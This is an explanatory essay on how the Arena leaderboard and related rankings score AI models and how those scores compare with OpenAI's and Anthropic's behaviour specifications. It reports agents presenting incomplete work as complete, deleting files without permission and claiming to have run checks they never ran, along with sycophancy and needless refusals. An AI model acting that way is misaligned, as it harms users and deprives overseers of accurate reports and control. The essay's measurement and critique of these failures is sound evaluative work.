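Yes, and Arena has done so several times since 2024. It has adjusted its scores for length, formatting and tone, offered a ranking that counts factual accuracy, and started to rank AI agents partly on what they do. But a new formula changes the scores without changing the votes behind them. It therefore affects developers who pick the highest-scoring variant, not those who train on the raw votes, which still reflect the tastes that the formula removed from the scores.

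### Taking style out of the score

The ordinary arena rating explains each vote by the strength of the two models. In 2024 LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added four features of the answers to the same regression: length, headings, bold text and lists. Each feature gets its own number, almost as if it were another competitor in the battle:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A - β_B + γ_1 × z_1 + γ_2 × z_2 + γ_3 × z_3 + γ_4 × z_4)

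β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and σ turns the total into a probability. Each z is the difference between the answers in one feature, and each γ is that feature's effect on votes. The regression finds the values of β and γ that best fit the votes, and Arena then ranks the models by β alone.

The differences are relative. For each feature:

z = (amount in A - amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

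A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). LMSYS also rescaled each z to make the effects comparable.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less each for lists, headings and bold text. If LMSYS rescaled the variables to standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 rating points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the effect of lists more than tripled, which suggests that much of formatting's appeal comes from the added length.

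The table shows how some models' places changed. Models can share a place.

| Model | Place among all prompts, before and after | Place among hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Mistral Large 2 (open) | 16 → 13 | 7 → 7 |
| Athene 70B (open) | 16 → 16 | 11 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
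| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Two small closed models fell the most. None of the open models near the top fell, so their high rankings at that time don't seem to have depended on style.

In 2025 Arena added emojis and tone to the regression, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each chatbot's tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Fradkin and colleagues later estimated that answers with a positive tone would win only 51% of the time if accuracy and length were held constant. Their category was milder than Arena's, but the gap suggests that cheerful answers won mostly for reasons other than tone.

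Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking the model to insult them as a joke. A correction for tone treats these requested insults the same as unrequested rudeness.

By August 2025, Arena seems to have been controlling for length and formatting by default in its text ranking. In that month's changelog, it exempted its new search ranking because style affects votes differently there, and it would have needed an exemption only if control was the norm. Arena also promised to extend sentiment control to every category, but it is unclear whether that control became part of the default score.

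### What the correction misses, and what it removes by mistake

The regression can only correct for traits that someone has measured. Any other trait that wins votes stays in β and is mistaken for quality. An answer can calmly endorse a terrible plan without emojis, headings or a cheerful tone, so neither correction would account for that kind of sycophancy. LMSYS mentioned that the method could also cover words associated with refusal. That would reduce the penalty for declining, but equally for sensible and needless refusals.

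Using data from compar:IA, the French government's arena, *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found a trait that few people would have thought to measure. From March 2026, when a visitor's opening prompt repeated an earlier one, the site randomly chose whether to show a stored answer from the same model or generate a fresh one. The stored answer appeared all at once, while the fresh one appeared gradually as the model wrote it.

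The same 265 texts won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once, although the site's designers had expected speed to help. On Arena's scale, that is a difference of about 200 points, or six times the gap between first and fifteenth place on the text ranking in November 2026.

compar:IA also lets voters attach reasons to their votes, which might seem a good way to find out what they value. But voters described the instant answers as less complete and more often incorrect, although the wording was identical. They seem to have given sincere reasons that weren't the real ones.

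Style control can also overcorrect. Suppose one model's answers are a standard deviation longer than its rivals' because it shows its working on difficult problems, while another's are just as long because it repeats itself. The correction takes about 43 points from each. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. It hoped to run randomised trials, which could vary an answer's length while keeping its substance the same.

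### Counting facts as well as votes

In July 2026, Arena began offering a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. An automated system takes a random sample of battles and splits each answer into individual claims. It keeps the claims that anyone could check on the web, then uses AI search agents to estimate the probability that each is true. A claim about the president's age is checkable, for example, but "The current president is doing a good job" isn't.

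The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win. Arena then looks for ratings that fit both kinds of result. Apart from a small technical term, it minimises:

total error = (1 - w) × error in predicting votes + w × error in predicting factual results

The default weight, w, is 25%. At 0% the ranking depends only on votes, and at 100% only on facts.

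Arena checked over 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles. Answers averaged five checkable claims each, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one mistake (1 - 0.87^5). A voter who asks about something unfamiliar has little chance of catching such a mistake.

Most open models lost points as the weight on the factual score rose, but Mistral Medium 3.5 and a Tencent model did not. OpenAI's and xAI's models held steady or gained, while Anthropic's and Google's held steady or lost. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's factual score and its popularity with voters. Google's most factual models were still its older Gemini 2.5 models.

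In the ranking's factual comparison, a model that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. A refusal can therefore never lose on facts, though it will usually lose the vote. This should help models that admit they don't know something, since voters tend to punish that admission.

The system does less to discourage long answers. Because it averages over claims, an answer with two errors in ten claims does no worse than an answer with one error in five. A developer can still gain votes by making answers longer, as long as the share of true claims doesn't fall.

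The automated checker could also make the same factual errors as the models it checks. Arena adjusts the checker's probabilities against a set of verified claims, which should help. In September 2026, Arena also reported that AI judges comparing whole answers pick their own responses 70% more often than people do. Checking a fact, such as a president's age, leaves less room for this bias than judging which essay is better.

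At launch, the factual ranking was also easy to overlook. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), visitors had to open the filters, choose "Corrections" and select the factual ranking. Developers advertise their place on the ranking that people see first, so an optional correction gives them less reason to change their models than a default one would.

### Scoring what agents do

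Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, covers agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Arena assigns models to sessions at random and compares the results:

effect of a model = average result with that model - average result across all models

Random assignment matters because users who choose their own model may give different models different tasks. Arena launched the ranking with five signals from each session instead of a vote between two answers.

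| Signal | A model does well if... | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | the user clicks to approve the finished task | the user |
| Praise and complaints | the user's messages contain more praise than complaint | the user |
| Steerability | the user accepts its fix after correcting it | the user |
| Bash recovery | it recovers quickly from a failed command | the computer's response |
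| Tool hallucination | it doesn't call tools that don't exist | the record of tool calls |

Three of the five still depend on the user's reaction. That reaction is better informed than most arena votes, since someone who receives a broken spreadsheet can open it before clicking "approve". But a convincing false report of success could still earn approval. Arena noticed agents presenting incomplete work as complete and called this "Bluffing".

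Steerability has a different weakness. Accepting a mistaken correction can satisfy the user as much as accepting a valid one. Arena also observed that agents often sounded firm when they disagreed with users but rarely kept their position, and none of the five signals directly rewarded them for keeping it.

Arena later found that two of its rules rewarded the wrong thing. Until the end of September, it measured steerability only after a user had corrected the model, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Arena now assesses every turn it can judge. The bash signal likewise excluded sessions without a failed command. Since October it has measured failures per command, so a session with no failures counts in the model's favour.

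Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows that the system had grown to 69 models and over a million sessions by 22 November. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, was 258 points ahead of the model in fifteenth place, compared with 34 on the text ranking. The two scales may not be equivalent, but a slightly better manner probably matters less when models differ this much in how well they get work done.

Users can't complain about failures they don't notice. The Alignment Index, launched on 8 October, measures such failures in agents' sessions, including taking actions without permission, attributing statements to the wrong source and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions and found that newer generations did better, but that even leading models had deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5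 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers.

If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300. A failure that occurs in 1% of sessions would turn up about 33 times, and the estimated rate would have a margin of error of roughly 0.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one, but not from a 1.2% one.

The Alignment Index gives developers a reason to make agents that stay within their instructions and report honestly on their work. Arena doesn't list flattery among the failures, so an agent could praise every business plan it read and still do well. Alignment also has its own page, and the Coding Index combines task completion, praise, steerability and command-line reliability, so a developer can rise on the Coding Index without improving on alignment.

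### A ranking that rewards refusal

On 3 December 2026 Arena published a ranking in which models score higher for refusing harmful requests, the opposite of what its voters reward. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), describes the method. Arena took 735 harmful requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, which acted as agents in a sandbox with no internet access. AI judges then assessed whether the agent had helped.

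The models helped in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, helped in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Given this wide range, it seems unlikely that voters have pushed all open models towards the same refusal policy.

MiniMax's model helped at least once in five attempts with 68.3% of the requests. If it had had an independent 44.2% chance of helping on each attempt, the figure would have been about 95%. So its answers were fairly consistent: it nearly always accepted some requests and nearly always declined others. Nobody pressed the models to change their answers between attempts.

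Agents that began by using a tool went on to help in 26.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text. In 29.5% of cases, the agent took some action before refusing, but voters in a chat ranking would see only the refusal.

Because all 735 requests were harmful, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that avoids this by testing whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index also tests whether refusals hold when users try common tricks. A developer who wanted to do well both on that index and in Arena's votes would need to cut needless refusals and keep the justified ones.

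### Entry rules and suspicious votes

Arena changed its entry rules after Meta advertised the score of an unreleased Llama 4 model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Since September 2025, if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has labelled the model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models still had the label on the Coding Index in November.

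Developers can still test several variants under codenames. According to Arena's FAQ, a variant joins the public ranking, under its official name, only if it meets both the developer's criteria for release and Arena's requirements. This makes it harder to repeat the Llama 4 episode, but developers can still choose the variant that voters like best. Arena presents that as an advantage, telling visitors that their voice can "directly influence which models move forward".

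Anyone can vote, so people with an interest in the result could try to recognise a model and favour it. Anonymous battles and Arena's vote filters make this harder. But the filter for abnormal voting patterns could also remove sincere votes, since the votes of someone with very unusual tastes may look random.

### Would different voters choose differently?

Changing the voters would probably change how much some traits matter, but it might not help models that refuse requests. The preference for longer answers would be hard to shift, since both experts and non-experts favoured them in MultiPref, and few Arena users prefer shorter ones.

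Preferences about decoration would be easier to reverse. Emojis give responses a small advantage on Arena, but so many users already dislike them that a modest change in who votes could turn that advantage into a disadvantage.

PRISM recruited people from a wide range of backgrounds. They cared more about courtesy than Arena's voters did, perhaps because of the topics they discussed, but they disliked refusals at least as clearly. Recruiting more varied voters therefore doesn't seem to be enough to stop a leaderboard from penalising models that refuse.

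Instructions may matter more than demographics, since the judges who marked down harmful answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data had to consider harm. Arena could ask visitors which answer was more responsible as well as which was better, and the same people would probably pick different winners for each question.

compar:IA changes the language and the country but attracts much the same kind of visitor. It does show how much depends on what a site counts. In 324,029 conversations, Chen and colleagues found that slower answers gained no detectable advantage in votes. But each doubling of the wait for the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask another question. A ranking based on continued use would favour faster models, while a ranking based on the same visitors' votes would hardly notice speed.

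### Who pays for the ranking

Arena sells evaluations to developers, including some that it ranks. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) put the service's annualised revenue at $30 million in January, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that it had reached $100 million by June. The October investment described in the first article valued the company at $3.1 billion.

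Arena announced the investment on the day it launched the Alignment Index, and connected the two. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena argued that fixed tests fail once models recognise them, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe and behaves as people expect. Arena also has a commercial reason to measure this, because businesses that buy AI want to know whether an agent will delete their files.

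Some evidence counts against favouritism. The factual ranking lowered the scores of most of the top models, including some from Anthropic and Google, and Arena published the results anyway. Arena also explains many of its rule changes in a public log, where it says that "the community and our customers" should understand them.

The December safety ranking raises more doubt about Arena's neutrality, because it exposed the failures of open models and left out closed ones such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Arena called the ranking a preview and said it would test closed models in the same way. Its claim to neutrality will be stronger if it does so and publishes poor results for large customers as readily as it published MiniMax's.

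Arena has also begun to train models. In October, its researchers used 5 million of its image votes and written criteria to improve FLUX.2-dev, an open image model. The model then reached second place on Arena's own ranking.

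## Do the votes add up to an alignment target, and does it differ from what labs write down?

The votes only partly add up to an alignment target, and that target only partly differs from what labs write down. Arena's votes favour full, definite answers and count heavily against refusals. They also discourage admitting uncertainty, which conflicts with the documents OpenAI and Anthropic have published. But labs and voters agree that needless refusals are bad, and other rankings reward different traits. Many open models also come from developers who seem to have no comparable document, so there is no written target for the votes to contradict.

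A written target here means a behaviour specification, a developer's published account of how its models should behave. An implicit alignment target is the behaviour that a ranking would produce if developers optimised for it, though nobody wrote it down. The argument that open models have such a target runs as follows:

1. Rankings reward the same traits year after year.
2. Developers optimise their models for the rankings.
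3. The traits that rankings reward differ from those in behaviour specifications.
4. So rankings draw open models towards a target that nobody wrote down.

The second premise holds for some developers some of the time. Meta built a version of Llama 4 Maverick to suit voters, and NVIDIA trained a judge on their votes. But NVIDIA also corrected for voter preferences it didn't share, and newer Qwen models refuse more harmful requests than older ones, which voters don't want. Rankings are therefore at most one influence among several. The first and third premises depend on which preferences the votes express. Most voters give no reasons, so researchers have to infer those preferences from their choices.

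### Turning votes back into principles

In 2022 Anthropic researchers introduced constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, called a constitution, an AI model judges answers by it, and the developer trains on those judgements. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process in reverse. They start with the votes and search for a short list of principles that would lead an AI judge to the same choices:

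best constitution = the list of at most n principles that maximises agreement

Agreement is the share of comparisons in which a judge following the list picks the same answer as the voter.

An AI model first reads two answers, learns which one won, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. After it has done this for many votes, software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The judge then applies each remaining principle to every pair, and either picks an answer or marks the principle as irrelevant. The method drops principles that mislead the judge or apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs, and ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones.

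To test whether the method could find tastes that an AI judge doesn't share, the researchers took AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons between AI answers, and reversed the verdicts. With no constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed verdicts. With a constitution recovered from 65 of them, it agreed with 66% of the verdicts in a separate set. When the researchers skipped the testing step and kept a random selection of the guesses, agreement fell to 41%, so an AI model's untested guesses about why an answer won are unreliable.

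They then looked for biases in real votes. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 votes, half from Arena and half from PRISM, the collection of conversations about controversial topics. They picked by hand the principles that looked like biases and tested them on 5,115 Arena votes and 7,490 from PRISM. The table gives some results. A figure below 50% means people tended to choose the other answer.

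| Choose the answer that... | Arena votes where it applied | Correct on Arena | Correct on PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| provides a numbered list | 46% | 62% | 72% |
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 97% | 57% | 58% |
| takes a definitive stance without nuance | 11% | 57% | 49% |
| feels more casual and friendly | 61% | 43% | 41% |
| emphasises neutrality over information | 10% | 41% | 58% |
| contains redundant information | 13% | 40% | 35% |
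| avoids acknowledging the issue's complexity | 10% | 38% | 37% |
| uses ambiguous or non-committal language | 1% | 30% | 47% |
| is overly general and vague | 10% | 27% | 26% |

These principles look worse than the voter preferences behind them. The judge found one answer "overly lengthy" in 97% of Arena pairs, which can't be true, so it was probably just picking the longer one. Voters liked length but disliked redundancy, and they liked a firm stance but disliked answers that ignored an issue's complexity. Together, these preferences describe roughly what a good teacher would give, a full, specific answer that takes a clear position.

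The table isn't a complete constitution either, because the researchers chose to include only suspicious principles. Findeis and colleagues add that very different lists of principles can fit the same votes equally well, and that a principle can predict votes without being anyone's reason for voting. The method can also miss biases, especially subtle ones that affect few votes.

Still, the votes do seem to reflect something like a short list of preferences. The 32 features that Movva and colleagues extracted from Arena votes captured most of what a reward model could predict from the full text. A developer who trained a model on those votes would be training it toward much the same preferences, even without knowing what they were.

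### Whether voters' tastes hold still

A target that moved every few months would be hard to train towards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, published in November 2026, tests how steady Arena voters' preferences are by tracking their votes on models that never changed. Each was either a dated release of a closed model or an open model with a single set of published weights. The paper covers 1,260,967 blind votes on pairs of these models from May 2023 to August 2024.

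For the same pair of models, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share also rose in each of 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder questions could have caused this, but the rise was almost as large after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. Changes to the site didn't account for it either. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. (The log identifies voters by network address, so "the same voter" sometimes means a household or an office.)

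Voters' standard for an acceptable answer rose between January and August 2024, but those who chose between the answers picked the stronger model about as often as before. Since the ranking depends on those choices, this is fairly good evidence for the first premise.

The study's evidence is incomplete, because voters could have stopped favoring emojis and started favoring tables without changing how often the stronger model won. The study couldn't check this because its log contains no text, and the log ends in August 2024. But separate studies have found a preference for longer answers in votes from both 2024 and 2025.

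The rising standard affects how developers should use old votes. If a developer mixes votes from 2023 and 2024 to train a model that predicts whether people will find an answer acceptable, the same answer may be marked acceptable in one year's data and unacceptable in the next. The study suggests keeping some unchanged models in an arena as a reference. When the researchers used other models' results to correct for the drift, the average monthly rise for 18 frequently judged models fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

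Even stable preferences don't quite amount to an alignment target. The regressions that researchers fit to votes usually give each trait a fixed weight. If the weight on length is positive, a longer answer always does better in the regression, however long both already are. Real voters must lose patience at some point, but a ranking only shows developers that voters prefer longer answers, not how long is too long. A specification can set limits, for example by listing requests a model should decline.

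### Comparing the votes with the labs' texts

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values that now underlie the spec: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also deleted most of the detailed style rules. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI wants style to depend more on each user's preferences.

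Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec take different approaches, so the labs' texts don't form a single target either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks OpenAI's latest revision has widened the gap. OpenAI removed passages about loving humanity and being curious along with the style rules, which Mowshowitz considers a mistake because loving humanity isn't a matter of style.

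Both companies say their models can depart from these documents. KIberblick quotes OpenAI as writing that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the document's ideals, and the constitution itself exempts some specialised models. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* similarly distinguishes OpenAI's goals from what appears in a user's chat. The table therefore compares two sets of aims rather than the behaviour of any model.

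| Trait | Which way rankings pull | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Against refusals, justified or not | Keep to firm safety limits and help with the rest | Avoid serious harm, but count needless refusals as a cost |
| Flattery | Slightly towards agreement, barely towards compliments | Help people reflect instead of seeking immediate approval | Don't flatter |
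| Admitting uncertainty | Against it | Be truthful about what the model is unsure of | Match confidence to the evidence |
| Emotional reliance | Little sign on Arena, but usage charts reward it | Avoid encouraging it (2025 version) | Avoid encouraging reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection |
| Sexual content | Towards it when users ask | Never involving minors, and erotica only in certain contexts (2025 version) | Never involving minors |
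| User autonomy | Towards doing what the user asked | Warn people, then let them decide | Respect people's choices, especially when the risk is their own |

The labs share much of the voters' irritation with refusals. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, aimed to cover every reason its models should refuse, so a refusal for any other reason is a mistake. It also promised to let people explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions". Anthropic counts moralising and unnecessary caveats as failures too. The labs and the voters disagree about justified refusals. Voters tolerate these somewhat more than unjustified ones, but a model still ranks higher if it complies.

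Labs and voters also differ over how a model should decline. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people preferred a deliberately vague answer to an open refusal. Anthropic asks Claude to be open about declining and not to present a weakened answer as its best effort. A developer who followed people's ratings would break Anthropic's rule, but the model would seem more helpful.

The votes seem to conflict most clearly with what labs write down when a model admits uncertainty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's idea of honesty as being truthful about what a model knows, does and is uncertain about. On Arena, answers that admit limits tend to lose, and so do vague ones. But some of those losses are fair. If one model knows when a law took effect and the other admits that it doesn't, a voter who picks the first is rewarding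 knowledge. The votes conflict with honesty only if people prefer a wrong guess to "I don't know". Testing that would require battles in which neither model knows the answer.

The Model Spec also warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails to use its abilities where people need them most. Its example is a user who wants to send an angry email and might regret it later. The model can point out the possible regret, but shouldn't treat its guess as a decision the user has already made. Arena voters judge an answer minutes after it arrives, and can't change their vote after the email has gone out.

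Emotional reliance hardly comes up in Arena's short conversations, but OpenAI tries to measure and reduce it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test for it, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. A chart that ranks roleplay models by usage rewards emotional reliance, because a user who becomes dependent on a character adds to the model's usage total.

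The labs' caution about sexual content partly reflects their position as companies. OpenAI (2025) lists maintaining its "license to operate" by avoiding legal and reputational harm among the goals of its Model Spec. Such risks can give a company a good business reason to limit erotica, but they have little bearing on whether adults should read it. Voters who reward an erotic story and people who run models at home don't face those risks.

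Style is harder to compare now that OpenAI has dropped most of its style rules. The new Model Spec describes how a model should use memories and past conversations to work out what someone wants, but an Arena battle usually ends after one exchange with a stranger. Suppose 60% of visitors like long answers, 40% like short ones, and nothing in the prompt reveals which. A model would then win the most votes by giving everyone long answers, even though a model that had information about each user's preference could satisfy them all. The ranking therefore rewards good defaults more than the ability to adapt to a person over time.

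Inverse constitutional AI suggests a more direct test of the third premise. Researchers could give an AI judge the Model Spec as its constitution, have it decide thousands of Arena battles, measure how often it agreed with the voters, and read the battles where it didn't. The judge would need to be a model without strong tendencies of its own, since one trained on similar principles might make the same decisions with or without the Model Spec.

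### What open developers have written

Rewarded traits can differ from a published specification only if there is one. OpenAI, which makes the open-weight gpt-oss models, has published a specification. But the 2025 version covered the models that power OpenAI's products, so it is unclear how far it applies to a copy of gpt-oss on someone's laptop, which the owner can also retrain.

Other open developers have mostly published fragments. In its 2025 model card for Llama 4, Meta suggests a system prompt with instructions to be companionable, to listen when someone only wants to vent, never to lecture people and not to refuse political prompts. In its 2023 paper on its first model, Mistral 7B, Mistral offered a safety prompt of four short sentences, with instructions to be caring, respectful and truthful and to avoid harmful content. Companies also publish usage rules, but these restrict what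 people may do with a model rather than describing how it should behave.

Up to 2025, Meta, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and Z.ai (the developer of GLM) weren't known to have anything on the scale of the Model Spec or Claude's constitution. Such a document may exist anyway, or one of them may have published one since.

When a developer has no specification, whether the votes differ from its alignment target depends on what they are compared with. A model that never admits doubt is misaligned by OpenAI's specification, but Mistral and Qwen never agreed to follow that. The votes may not differ at all from the developer's own stated aims. Qwen and Z.ai have advertised closer alignment with human preferences, which votes measure directly, if crudely. Some of what Meta wrote down for Llama 4, such as never lecturing people, is also what voters reward.

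Some of the other labs have a written target set by law. Chinese rules on generated content apply to DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai regardless of what Arena's visitors prefer. Labs can also train with judge models that apply written principles, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Super. These constraints cover a few topics in detail and leave most of a model's manner open. Votes are likely to have the most influence where there are no written rules, such as on how much to praise a user's business plan.

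*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* rejects the idea that capable open models make the Model Spec irrelevant. One reason to agree is that developers often train open models on closed models' answers, so the open models may pick up parts of a specification those developers never adopted.

### One target or several

The rankings reward different things. Arena's voters penalise refusals, but there is little sign that refusals reduce a model's downloads. Roleplay charts reward characters that keep users coming back, and the UGI Leaderboard rewards willingness to comply. Chai's data showed that even within one app, the replies that best prolonged conversations weren't the best at bringing users back. A developer can't optimise for all of these at once, so they have to choose which ranking to prioritise.

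Individual voters differ too. Findeis and colleagues generated separate constitutions for two Arena visitors with contrasting tastes. Each constitution helped an AI judge predict that visitor's votes but worked poorly on the other's. The researchers had only 9 votes from one visitor and 12 from the other, and they tested each constitution on the votes it came from, so the result shows that such differences can exist but not how common they are.

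They found something similar in PRISM. People born in one region ranked the open model Mistral 7B unusually high, and their constitution suggested they liked its brevity. People born in another region ranked Llama 2 7B unusually low, and their constitutions often called for more detail. Averaging the two groups into one ranking would hide both preferences.

The judges' instructions also matter. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, some people chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Constitutions recovered from 100 choices of one kind didn't transfer well to the other. Every constitution from the harmlessness data included a principle against promoting illegal actions, while those from the helpfulness data often concerned a helpful tone and engaging the user. Arena only asks voters which answer is better, so its implicit target depends partly on how its buttons are worded.

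If all developers were moving towards one target, their models should become more alike. In their later Feedback Forensics study, Findeis and colleagues used 500 Arena prompts to track about a year of releases in three closed families, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The families converged in how much they complimented the user, but differed noticeably in how much bold and italic text they used. Their treatment of ethical considerations was similar throughout. These mixed results fit several overlapping pressures better than a single strong one, though open models may have changed differently.

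### Who should decide how a model behaves

Even if votes and specifications were proven to differ, that wouldn't show which was right. Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes models without refusals, made an influential case for users in his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*. He argued that no company's values suit everyone, because people differ in their cultures and politics, and that built-in limits interfere with legitimate work such as writing a novel with evil characters. He also argued that people expect a computer they own to obey them, just as they expect their car to. He wanted a model without built-in values so that people could add their own.

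Nous Research, the company behind the Hermes models, takes a similar view and trains its models to follow the user's instructions closely and neutrally. It still accepts some limits. For Hermes 4, released in 2025, it built a test that rewards models for answering questions that others refuse, but rewards refusal on a few subjects, including harm to minors.

This position is strongest when the consequences affect only the user, as when an adult writes erotica at home. Hartford has recognised that offering a model to others is different, and advised people to add their own safeguards before running his Dolphin models as a public service. OpenAI also accepts part of the argument. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

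But Hartford's argument supports the user's own choice, and a leaderboard records other people's choices. Someone who downloads a refusal-removed model has decided how it should behave. If they download a general assistant and find that it agrees with everything, its behavior reflects the average preferences of strangers, and by Hartford's reasoning they have as much reason to complain as they would about a needless refusal.

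A second position is that a momentary choice can conflict with a person's considered interests. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* argues that sycophancy is dangerous partly because flattery changes the user. A chatbot that keeps confirming people's views can draw them into a feedback loop. On this view, collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem, because later votes would reflect how earlier answers changed the voters.

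The objection is that someone has to decide what a person's considered interests are, and a company may decide in its own favour. OpenAI's answer is to raise the concern and leave the choice to the user, which is a reasonable compromise. Voters can also become more demanding with experience. The same people became harder to please between 2023 and 2024, though the study can't show that experience made them warier of flattery. A better measure would ask people again after a week whether they were glad they took the advice.

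People affected by an answer also have no vote on it. The visitor who asked whether to turn up at her sister's door could choose between the answers, but her sister, who may have had good reasons for her silence, could not. Someone who receives a fraudulent email that a model helped write has no vote either. OpenAI's value of care includes attention to those affected, which gives third parties some protection, but this depends on OpenAI's judgement of their interests, since they didn't vote on the Model Spec either.

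If numbers alone gave a mandate, Arena's voters, with their millions of votes, would have a better claim to one than the labs, which points to a weakness in the labs' own position. Anthropic names Amanda Askell as the constitution's primary author. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and other people and several Claude models contributed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have consulted members of the public about their principles, but the companies decided what to adopt.

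Each voter, however, picks the answer that suits one request, without considering whether every model should behave that way for everyone. Votes do cover many difficult cases, which specifications often don't. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Model Spec's examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

A written text has the advantage that people can read it and object to it. Mowshowitz could compare two versions of the Model Spec and complain that OpenAI had cut the passage about loving humanity. Nobody can object to a principle in the votes until a researcher has recovered it, and even then a different list of principles might fit the votes just as well. Anthropic has also released its constitution for anyone to use without permission, so a hobbyist who dislikes both the voters' tastes and Anthropic's can copy the text, delete the parts they reject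 and train a model on the rest.
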